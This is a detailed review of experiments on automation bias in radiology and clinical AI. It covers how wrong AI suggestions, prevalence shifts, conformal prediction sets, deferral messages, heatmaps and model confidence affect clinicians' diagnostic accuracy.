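The three groups perform almost equally well when the AI's suggestions are correct. Their differences in skill appear only when a suggestion is wrong, so a department that monitors its staff's performance with a mostly accurate AI may not notice who depends on it. Even the very experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average, got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

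The size of the drop is harder to interpret. No AI model produced the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is a high error rate. The radiologists also never categorised the mammograms without a suggestion, so some of the gap may exist because the correct suggestions helped them rather than because the wrong ones misled them.

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no AI. In the other three, the radiologists saw and heard a "normal" or "abnormal" result that the researchers had written. It was wrong for 12 patients, 4 with cancer and 8 without. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had partly seen through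 the cover story.

On the 4 cancers labelled normal, the remaining five radiologists missed 2.7% without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the session presented the result. On the 8 healthy patients labelled abnormal, they asked for a needless scan 51.4% of the time without AI and 80.5% to 86.0% with it. The miss rates rest on only 20 readings per session, and the 95% confidence interval for the 33.0% is 21.5% to 46.9%. An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues cite, found a similar effect with computer-aided detection. When the program missed a cancer, readers using it recognised the cancer in 21% of cases, compared with 46% for a separate group reading without it.

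Experience seems to protect readers better against a false mark than against a missing one. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. In the cases where the AI marked something harmless, the inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable in both conditions. An expert can look at the spot a false mark points to and recognise a normal variant of the artery, but has to search the whole image when a mark is missing.

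### Eye tracking on cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial AI product from Lunit and its real errors. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the AI, which marked any region it scored 10 or more out of 100. The researchers had deliberately included 28 examinations that the AI got wrong: 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy examinations it marked. It got the other 32 right, marking 26 cancers correctly and leaving 6 healthy examinations unmarked.

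On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. On the 14 healthy examinations that the AI falsely marked as suspicious, their median specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. The readers were therefore less likely to recall these women when using the AI, despite its marks.

This odd second result has at least two explanations. The readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. A mark scored 10 is technically a flag, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the spot is probably harmless.

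The other possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. All ten worked first without the AI and then with it, and in the second round they recalled fewer women both with and without cancer. A control group that read the set twice without AI would have settled the matter. Some evidence points against this explanation. Recall fell more for the missed cancers (32 percentage points) than for the healthy women (18), and Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements changed only where the AI was wrong. The exact size of the effect is still in doubt because the round with the AI always came second.

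On the missed cancers, the readers' rate of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell only about 6%, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. So small a change seems unlikely to explain why detections fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and then dismissed it, which would be closer to anchoring than to a failure to search.

In an experiment by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the regions the AI marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* reports that their overall accuracy improved. Looking less at unmarked tissue helps when the AI has marked the right place and harms when it has not.

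### When the gains outweigh the losses

Whether a reader and an AI together find more cancers than the reader alone depends on how often each situation arises. Suppose that AI help raises the reader's detection from 80% to 85% on the cancers that the AI flags. These two figures are assumptions. For the cancers it misses, take the fall from 71% to 39% that Taib and colleagues measured. If *Se* is the AI's own sensitivity, the pair finds more cancers than the reader alone only if

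5 × *Se* > 32 × (1 − *Se*),

which means that *Se* must exceed 32/37, or about 86%.

Out of 1,000 cancers, an AI with a sensitivity of 90% flags 900 and helps the reader find 45 more of those than they would alone. It misses the other 100, and the reader then misses 32 that they would have found without the AI, for a net gain of 13. At a sensitivity of 80%, the reader gains 40 and loses 64, so the AI would do harm overall, with a net loss of 24 cancers, even though its flags help the reader.

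The break-even point moves with the assumptions:

| Gain on flagged cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Sensitivity the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 32 points | 94% |
| 5 points | 32 points | 86% |
| 10 points | 32 points | 76% |
| 5 points | 16 points | 76% |

How much AI helps depends on who is reading. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that, a week after the eye-tracking study, the same journal published one in which AI help brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. Readers with more to gain can benefit even from a less sensitive AI, but they may also lose more when it is wrong, as the inexperienced radiologists in Cologne did.

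The loss on cancers the AI misses is a reason to lower the threshold. Taib's team advises vendors to minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks anyway. They also advise against increasing the number of marks, since reading took a median of 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. For any one classifier, these two pieces of advice conflict, because lowering the threshold to flag more cancers adds marks. More false marks may also make readers more likely to dismiss marks in general, which would shrink the gain on cancers the AI flags.

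### Too little weight on a good AI

When experimenters choose the AI's mistakes, they will find that clinicians follow it too much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead used ordinary hospital cases in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, and found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight.

In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. For each patient, a radiologist saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the X-ray with an AI's predictions, or all three. The AI gave a probability for each condition, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. To set the correct answers, the researchers counted a condition as present if five experienced chest radiologists gave it an average probability above 50%.

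The study combined three designs to account for order effects. In one, each radiologist saw a patient only once and went through the four kinds of information in random order. In another, radiologists saw every patient under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, the AI always came second, as in the eye-tracking study. The researchers found no sign that order affected the quality of the diagnoses, though radiologists got faster with practice. This somewhat strengthens the case that the AI caused the fall in the mammography study, although reading chest X-rays is a different task.

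The AI agreed with the expert panel better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' probability estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the clinical history improved accuracy by about 4%. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident, and mostly right, that a condition was absent.

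More information should never make a perfectly rational reader worse, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the errors that could produce this pattern. They describe a radiologist's belief after seeing the AI as

log-odds after = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds before),

where the evidence from the AI is the logarithm of how much more common its prediction is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. For a perfect reader, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the evidence counts only what the AI adds to what the reader already knows. The model that best fitted the data departed from this in two ways. The radiologists gave the AI less weight than their own view (*b* was below *d*), and they treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

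An invented case shows how this can make a decision worse. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction is four times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. But the prediction is based mostly on the same patch, and among patients with such a patch it is only 1.5 times as common in the diseased as in the healthy. The correct new odds are therefore 1.5 to 4, or 27%. If the radiologist counts the patch twice, the odds become even, or 50%. If the radiologist also gives the AI half weight, the factor of four becomes two and the answer is 33%. With a threshold of 30% for ordering a follow-up scan, the radiologist would have been right not to order one before seeing the AI's prediction, but now orders it.

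Underweighting alone can't cause this. A reader who moves too little in the right direction will sometimes fail to correct a mistake, but will never abandon a correct decision for a wrong one. Double counting can push a reader past the right answer. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore reduce underweighting but could make double counting worse.

The researchers then calculated which cases should go to a radiologist alone, to the AI alone, or to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Few cases belonged in the last group, but far more would if radiologists combined the information correctly. This conclusion assumes the panel's opinion is correct, which is reasonable for many chest conditions because no definitive test exists. It also depends on how these radiologists used the AI after a short introduction and 50 example cases.

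The apparent conflict with the mammography experiments arises mostly because the teams measured different cases. Taib's team measured the harm on cases where the AI was wrong, while Agarwal's team measured the average over all cases. Both results are consistent with readers who move partway towards every AI prediction, which is too little when the AI is right and too far when it is wrong.

### Anchoring and a ten-second countdown

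Tumour cell counts make this movement towards the AI easy to measure, because both the expert and the AI give a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

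AI help improved the estimates overall. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown. To measure how often the AI misled experts, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which one kind of DNA test requires. In 29 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side, in line with the AI. In 38, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side when the AI's estimate was wrong.

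That 7% could easily mislead because its denominator includes every judgement, even those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The risk to a correct expert facing a wrong AI must be higher. But some of the 38 changes would have happened without the AI. Someone who estimates 27% today may estimate 23% in two weeks without help, and the experiment had no second unaided round to measure how often this happens.

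The researchers also estimated that the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 in the final number and the AI's had 0.44. Leaving aside the model's small adjustments, an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, on the other side of the threshold. Giving equal weight to two equally good and independent estimates is sensible, so a weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself show a bias. The stronger evidence is that the AI's estimate still influenced experts, though less, when it was poor.

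Under the countdown, the weight experts gave the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Wrong reversals occurred in 19 of 280 judgements both with and without time pressure, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under pressure. With so few cases, this is only suggestive. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. A clinician's confidence after seeing the output is therefore a poor sign that the clinician has checked it.

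### How rarity changes what readers find

Triage also affects readers by changing how often they see disease. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this effect in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice, using invented names so that the radiologists wouldn't know which cases were part of the test. This raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%, still low enough to feel normal. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%.

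Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. All six laboratory readers found 7 of them, and at least one reader found each of the other 8. The usual explanation is that readers, like an AI, have a threshold for reporting disease. When disease is rare, they stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report it. This produces more misses and fewer false alarms, although the fall in false alarms in this experiment (from 27% to 20%) was not statistically significant. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues point out that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

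Simpler laboratory tasks give similar results. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, perhaps because the task was easy.

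A triage system creates this difference in prevalence every time it runs. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 32% of the flagged scans show disease, compared with only 0.6% of the unflagged scans. If radiologists read the two groups separately, they should become more willing to report disease in the flagged group and less willing in the unflagged group. The 5 diseased scans that the software missed are all in the unflagged group, where the missing flag and the rarity of disease both make radiologists more likely to report a scan as normal.

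The effects can also oppose each other. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. Without AI, their sensitivity was much higher than in the original screening of the same women (81% against 61%) and their specificity much lower (67% against 98%). They lacked earlier images for comparison, which may explain some of the false alarms. The AI, whose threshold suited ordinary screening, had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% on its own. When the radiologists could see its output, their sensitivity fell to 75% and their specificity rose to 86%, both closer to the AI's. They found 16 cancers that they had missed without AI, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

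One possible remedy for the unflagged group is to add known cancers to the reader's list. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this with planted targets in a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled, to 20%, which would be too high for any screening programme.

If rarity makes readers miss disease, removing healthy cases from their list should help them find more. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this could offset the cancers lost to rule-out triage. Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist who led the chest X-ray study above, and his colleagues applied the AI model Mirai to 114,229 past screening mammograms, of which 864 (0.76%) were from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They knew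 which cancers the radiologists had found at the time, and calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the low-scoring mammograms.

| | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms removed from reading | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers the radiologists had found | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers still on the list that the radiologists had missed | 66 | 129 |
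| Net extra misses if radiologists now find 30% of those | 121 | none |

At the lower threshold, the programme could save a third of the reading without missing more cancers overall, but only if the 30% is right. The researchers chose that figure as an illustration and have not measured it. By their figures, radiologists would have to find 30 of the 129 cancers they used to miss, or about 23%, to break even. If they found only 10%, the programme would miss about 17 more cancers than before. At the higher threshold, the programme would miss 75 more cancers than before even if radiologists found all 66.

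The experiments on rarity give some reason to doubt the 30%. Removing the low-scoring mammograms at the lower threshold raises the prevalence on the radiologists' list from 0.76% to about 1.1%. Evans's team compared prevalences of 1% and 50%, and in the simpler laboratory task it took a tenfold rise to cut misses by about half. A rise of less than half a percentage point is unlikely to reduce misses much on its own. Radiologists might still search harder because they know the AI kept these cases. Bernstein and colleagues call for an experiment in which readers work without AI and then with it at several thresholds.

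### From the laboratory to the clinic

In a laboratory, researchers can show the same reader the same image with different AI outputs and establish that a wrong output changes decisions. They can't establish this from hospital records, because each scan has one reading under one set of conditions. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein said that such reader studies take a lot of time and resources but are the best way to compare ways of working with AI.

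The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, and experiments could overestimate or underestimate it. The AI in the eye-tracking study erred on almost half the cases, which gives an attentive reader reason to distrust it. An AI that errs rarely may make readers less vigilant over months of use, and the study's ten readers had little experience of working with AI. For these reasons, the experiment would underestimate automation bias. But readers in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer from a missed cancer and nobody will sue, which could make them less careful than usual. Artificial conditions don't always distort the result, since chest X-ray readers in Agarwal's study performed about as well as the hospital radiologists who had first read the same cases. Screening experiments are probably more prone to distortion, because any practical test set contains far more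 cancer than a normal day's list.

Secretly inserting known cases into radiologists' regular work avoids several of these problems. None of the 14 radiologists in the Boston practice reported noticing that an inserted case was out of place, and Evans's team suggests using the method for routine quality checks. A hospital could insert cancers that it knows its AI misses and measure how often its radiologists catch them at normal prevalence and with their usual reading habits. This takes considerable work because staff have to invent patient records and keep reports on the inserted cases out of the official system.

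Even a perfect measurement on selected cases would not show how much good or harm the software does in a whole programme. In the earlier hypothetical screening programme, the system at its higher threshold flags 63 cancers and misses 7. If the software helped and hindered readers as much as in the break-even example, they would find about 3 more of the cancers it flags and about 2 fewer of those it misses, a net gain of roughly one cancer per 10,000 women. A trial would need millions of examinations to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

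## Experiments on showing confidence, explaining and abstaining

In most of the experiments described so far, a wrong output looked just like a right one. Designers can add information that helps the clinician judge the output. For example, a program might check a breathless patient's chest X-ray for pneumonia. A flag alone shows only that the score reached the threshold. A calibrated probability also shows how likely pneumonia is, which the doctor can compare with the risk at which antibiotics become worthwhile. A prediction set lists every diagnosis that the program cannot exclude at a chosen error rate. An explanation, such as a heatmap over the X-ray or a paragraph of reasoning, gives the doctor something to check. Under selective prediction, the program withholds its result on cases where it is likely to be wrong and reports that it has done so.

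Any of these could reduce automation bias, but only if clinicians respond to them as the designers expect.

### How a prediction set works

Conformal prediction turns a program's probabilities into sets of possible answers that contain the correct one at a guaranteed rate. A higher rate requires a larger set. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), the output at 95% confidence is "B or D" rather than a single disease.

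To build such sets for pneumonia, a hospital might take 19 past patients whose diagnosis it knows. For each one it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the correct answer. If a patient had pneumonia and the program gave pneumonia a probability of 80%, the score is 0.2. The hospital sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and, for 90% coverage, picks the one in position (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. Suppose that score is 0.7. A new patient's set then contains every answer with an error score of 0.7 or less, which means a probability of at least 30%.

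| Probability of pneumonia | Probability of no pneumonia | Prediction set | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 85% | No pneumonia | Release without review |
| 40% | 60% | Both | Defer to a clinician |
| 80% | 20% | Pneumonia | Flag |

The last column follows the rule in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the 19, the set contains the correct answer 90% of the time, however bad the program is. This guarantee holds because the new patient's error score is equally likely to land in any of 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them it is no higher than 0.7. A bad program produces more sets that contain both answers.

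That 90% is an average over all the groups of 19 patients the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, measured how much this matters using a classifier for nine types of colon tissue. When they calibrated it on sets of ten images, average coverage was above 90%, as guaranteed, but 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

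### Coverage for the patients who are ill

The guarantee also averages over ill and healthy patients, which is a bigger problem for triage. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, 50 of them diseased, a program that answers "healthy" every time is right for 95% of the scans. It meets a 90% guarantee and misses everyone. Li and colleagues give the general limit. If *α* is the permitted error rate and *π* the prevalence, the guarantee ensures coverage among diseased patients of only

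1 − *α* / *π*,

or zero when that is negative. With an error rate of 10% and a prevalence of 5%, diseased patients have no protection at all.

Li and colleagues then looked for this failure in real records. They took a model that predicts death within two years from lung cancer patients' clinical data and applied it to 123 patients from a different dataset, 28 of whom had died. Deaths were rarer in this dataset, so they applied a common correction, shifting the model's probabilities to match the new death rate. Before the shift, every patient went to human review. Afterward, only 42.5% did, and overall coverage went from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The cohort was small, the result varied widely between random splits of the data, and a second model showed no such change, so the 39% shouldn't be used to predict how other systems will perform.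 Still, the experiment shows that coverage can stay on target while releases become dangerous, so a hospital that monitored only coverage and workload could mistake such a change for a success.

The obvious fix is to calibrate separately on diseased patients. When Li's team did this, the share of deaths released without human review fell to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients went back to review because there were too few deaths to calibrate on. For an error rate of *α*, the method needs at least 1/*α* − 1 diseased patients before it can release anyone, which is 9 for an error rate of 10% and 99 for 1%. A breast-screening programme with 70 cancers per 10,000 examinations would need about 14,000 examinations to collect 99.

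Proving that severe errors are rare takes still more cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) tested a conformal method on three imaging datasets and could certify a 5% limit on severe errors in two of them and a 1% limit in none. The datasets held too few severe cases to certify the 1% limit even if there had been no errors. By the standard calculation for a single claim, a system must handle 299 severe cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%.

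Caution also means more work for clinicians. In *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025), the system sent 90.4% of X-rays to a specialist, marked the rest for immediate intervention and cleared none as normal. The paper presents this as appropriate conservatism. It is probably safe, but it saves no reading, and giving nine in ten studies the same label does little to help a radiologist choose where to start.

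### Whether people decide better with sets

Experiments on showing people prediction sets have mostly used ordinary photographs, and their results are mixed. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists in all three of its tasks. But *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) compared sets with the program's single best guess and found no significant difference in accuracy, although people trusted the program more when they saw sets.

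In medicine, prediction sets often contain the correct label when the model's top guess is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which covers cancer classification, they did so in 79.7% of such cases. Long sets achieve this partly by including nearly every class, and *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that they often contained classes the experts considered unlikely.

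Most triage programs have only two possible answers. An answer set that contains both is equivalent to abstaining, so its value depends on what a clinician does after being told that the program has abstained.

### Withholding the output

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all from hospital medicine, to choose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. The 45 cases came from real patients and included the history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The failure could come from pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (intravenous diuretics), chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids), any combination of these, or none. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the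 right answer.

Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. The AI gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, which the researchers had rescaled so that 50 was the threshold for classifying the condition as present. A score of 60 therefore did not mean a 60% chance. In three of the six cases, at least one score was badly wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, they replaced the badly wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest.

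Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to choose which AI scores to withhold, whereas real software has to estimate which of its outputs are wrong. They also deliberately withheld a few correct scores, which made up about 11% of all those withheld. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to near-perfect withholding. The figures below cover only the treatment decisions for which the AI's score was wrong, or would have been withheld.

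| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Missed treatment rose from 31% without AI to 41% among clinicians who saw the wrong score and 42% among those who saw the deferral message. Withholding the score eliminated nearly all of the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. The paper's full title says that selective prediction increases false negatives, which is true compared with no AI but not compared with showing the wrong score.

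Developers usually evaluate selective prediction by simulation, assuming that when the AI withholds a prediction, clinicians handle the case as they would without AI. A simulation based on that assumption would have predicted 62% correct decisions and 31% missed treatments.

### Why "the model defers to you" is not neutral

A clinician might see a high score for pneumonia, a low one for COPD and the deferral message beside heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why heart failure goes untreated in this case. The clinician may take the message to mean that the model found nothing. Pneumonia may also come to mind more easily, because the screen has just presented it as likely, and seem to explain the patient's condition.

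Misunderstanding does not fully explain how the clinicians reacted to deferrals. Before seeing any, they could not continue until they had picked the correct meaning from three options, which was that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But someone can answer correctly and still react differently a few cases later, when two scores are on the screen and one is missing.

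With real software, a deferral would often be a reason for more suspicion. Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease, and defers on the 100 whose scores are closest to its threshold. If 15 of those 100 have the disease, a deferred patient has a 15% risk, three times the average, and a clinician would be wrong to relax on seeing the deferral.

The comparison between showing and withholding the AI's scores was randomised, but the comparison with no AI was not, because the unaided cases always came first. Clinicians may therefore have become less willing to treat as the survey went on. Missed treatments fell slightly, from 15% to between 11% and 13%, for conditions where the AI was right, which is evidence against such a drift, although good advice could have hidden it. A further limitation is that the researchers preregistered diagnosis, not treatment, as the main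 outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with wrong scores and 62% when those scores were withheld. Missed diagnoses still rose from 39% to 46% when the AI deferred, while false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. This pattern would be expected if clinicians treated the message as a mild "no", but neither change was statistically significant.

Most of the effect came from the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points under deferral, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had used one. Experience with such tools may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to separate these explanations.

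Withholding some of the AI's scores, known as selective prediction, still gave the best overall accuracy. Where the AI was right, clinicians' accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% when they saw every score and 83% with selective prediction. Weighting by how often the AI was right and wrong across the 45 cases gives roughly 73% correct decisions without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with selective prediction. However, selective prediction also left more patients untreated for the conditions on which the AI deferred, and in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

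### Heatmaps and written explanations

A system can show the grounds for a doubtful output instead of hiding it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category, making them wrong but plausible. In half of the readings with altered advice, the radiologist saw the advice before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist recorded an opinion first and could then revise it.

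| Readings in which the altered advice misled the radiologist | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown before the radiologist's decision | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| Advice shown after a first opinion | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The heatmap appears to halve both kinds of error. The benefit appears smaller in the researchers' adjusted analysis, where the odds ratio of 0.56 for advice shown first corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%. The heatmap round also came last, after the radiologists had seen each mammogram twice and worked with this AI once.

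A more basic reason for doubt is that the researchers created the errors by altering the category after the model had produced it. If the heatmap still reflected the model's original analysis, radiologists could have used it to spot the alteration, for example when it showed nothing remarkable beside a suspicious category. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis. If the model overlooked a cancer, the heatmap would show little at that site, which could further reassure the radiologist.

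Heatmaps can also make radiologists more willing to follow the AI, which helps only when the AI is right. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but radiologists reported that a plausible heatmap combined with a stated certainty of 70–80% led them to change their first decision.

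The format of a written explanation can affect diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists a language model's diagnosis in one of several forms. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with working without the model, 7.2% compared with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, the list made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use such lists every day. Step-by-step reasoning contains particular claims that a radiologist can compare with the image, whereas a list gives them little to check.

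### A warning from other models

An explanation leaves the checking to the clinician, but a system can also warn clinicians which answers to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial from June 2026, tested such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. The treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating and traffic light were both based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

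Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Everyone in that group got both cues, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have caused the difference, because an average accuracy does not show which three recommendations were bad.

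An earlier study in Japan, *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, supports that reading. It compared ten physicians who judged for themselves whether to trust the AI on each case with ten who did not. The first group got 41.5% of the diagnoses right and the second 46%, a difference well within chance. The physicians' judgements about trust were correct only 61.5% of the time, and asking doctors to make such judgements does little if they have no way to tell good outputs from bad.

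The traffic light's reliability depends on the models behind it. They probably catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, because language models learn from much the same material and may make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake would strengthen the automation bias that the nudge was meant to reduce.

### Whether a model's own confidence is usable

The simplest warning that a model may be wrong is its own confidence. This works only if confidence falls when the model is wrong, especially when the error is dangerous. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) examined this in emergency triage. The study used language models to turn 4,041 real emergency department records into conversations between a triage clinician and a patient, with each speaker limited to facts available at the time. Eleven models then used completed conversations to score each of the five levels of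 the Emergency Severity Index. The highest-scoring level was the model's answer, and that score was its confidence.

Zhu and colleagues defined severe under-triage as assigning level 4 or 5 to a patient whom the hospital had recorded as level 1 or 2. Most of the models with enough of these errors to compare were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. For these models, a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a nurse would miss many of the worst mistakes. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, however, were less confident when they severely under-triaged a patient than when they answered correctly. They also made fewer multi-level errors than several of the open-weight models, although they under-triaged 37% and 41% of all patients, respectively, by at least one level.

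For a model's confidence to provide a useful warning, it must be lower on average when the model is wrong, but that is not enough. Suppose a model severely under-triages 10 of 1,000 patients, and a confidence limit flags 7 of them along with a quarter of everyone else. A nurse then has to recheck about 255 patients to find 7, or one in 36. Rechecking might be worth a minute per patient in an emergency department, but nearly all the warnings would be false alarms.

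The benchmark contains far more very ill patients than an ordinary department sees, which raises the rate of under-triage. Its correct answers are the triage levels that staff recorded at the time, but Zhu's team cites a study of more than five million visits that classified about a third of recorded levels as mistaken. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be more accurate than the recorded levels. This is less likely for severe under-triage, where the model's level differs from the recorded one by at least two.

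One model, MedGemma-1.5-4B, made no severe errors because it never assigned any patient level 4 or 5. Any triage system can avoid dangerous reassurance by never rating a patient as low urgency, and a department that counted only severe errors might mistake that for skill.

### Wording, timing and display

The deferral message in Jabbour's experiment described the model's behaviour and left the clinician to work out what it implied about the patient. A message such as "Heart failure: not assessed, still possible" would at least keep the diagnosis open. This plausibly works better, but these experiments did not test it. They do give reason to doubt that explaining deferral once, or requiring an entry for each condition, would be enough. The clinicians had already passed a check on what deferral meant, and the survey required them to rate the likelihood of all three conditions.

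A triage program should also signal an abstention differently from a low score. Annalise Enterprise, the stroke program described at the beginning, sends nothing when a scan scores below its threshold. If such a program also sent nothing when it abstained, the radiologist couldn't distinguish the two cases and would be equally reassured by both. Abstentions also need a place in a prioritised worklist. In the example where 15% of deferred patients had the disease, the deferred patients belong ahead of the unflagged ones.

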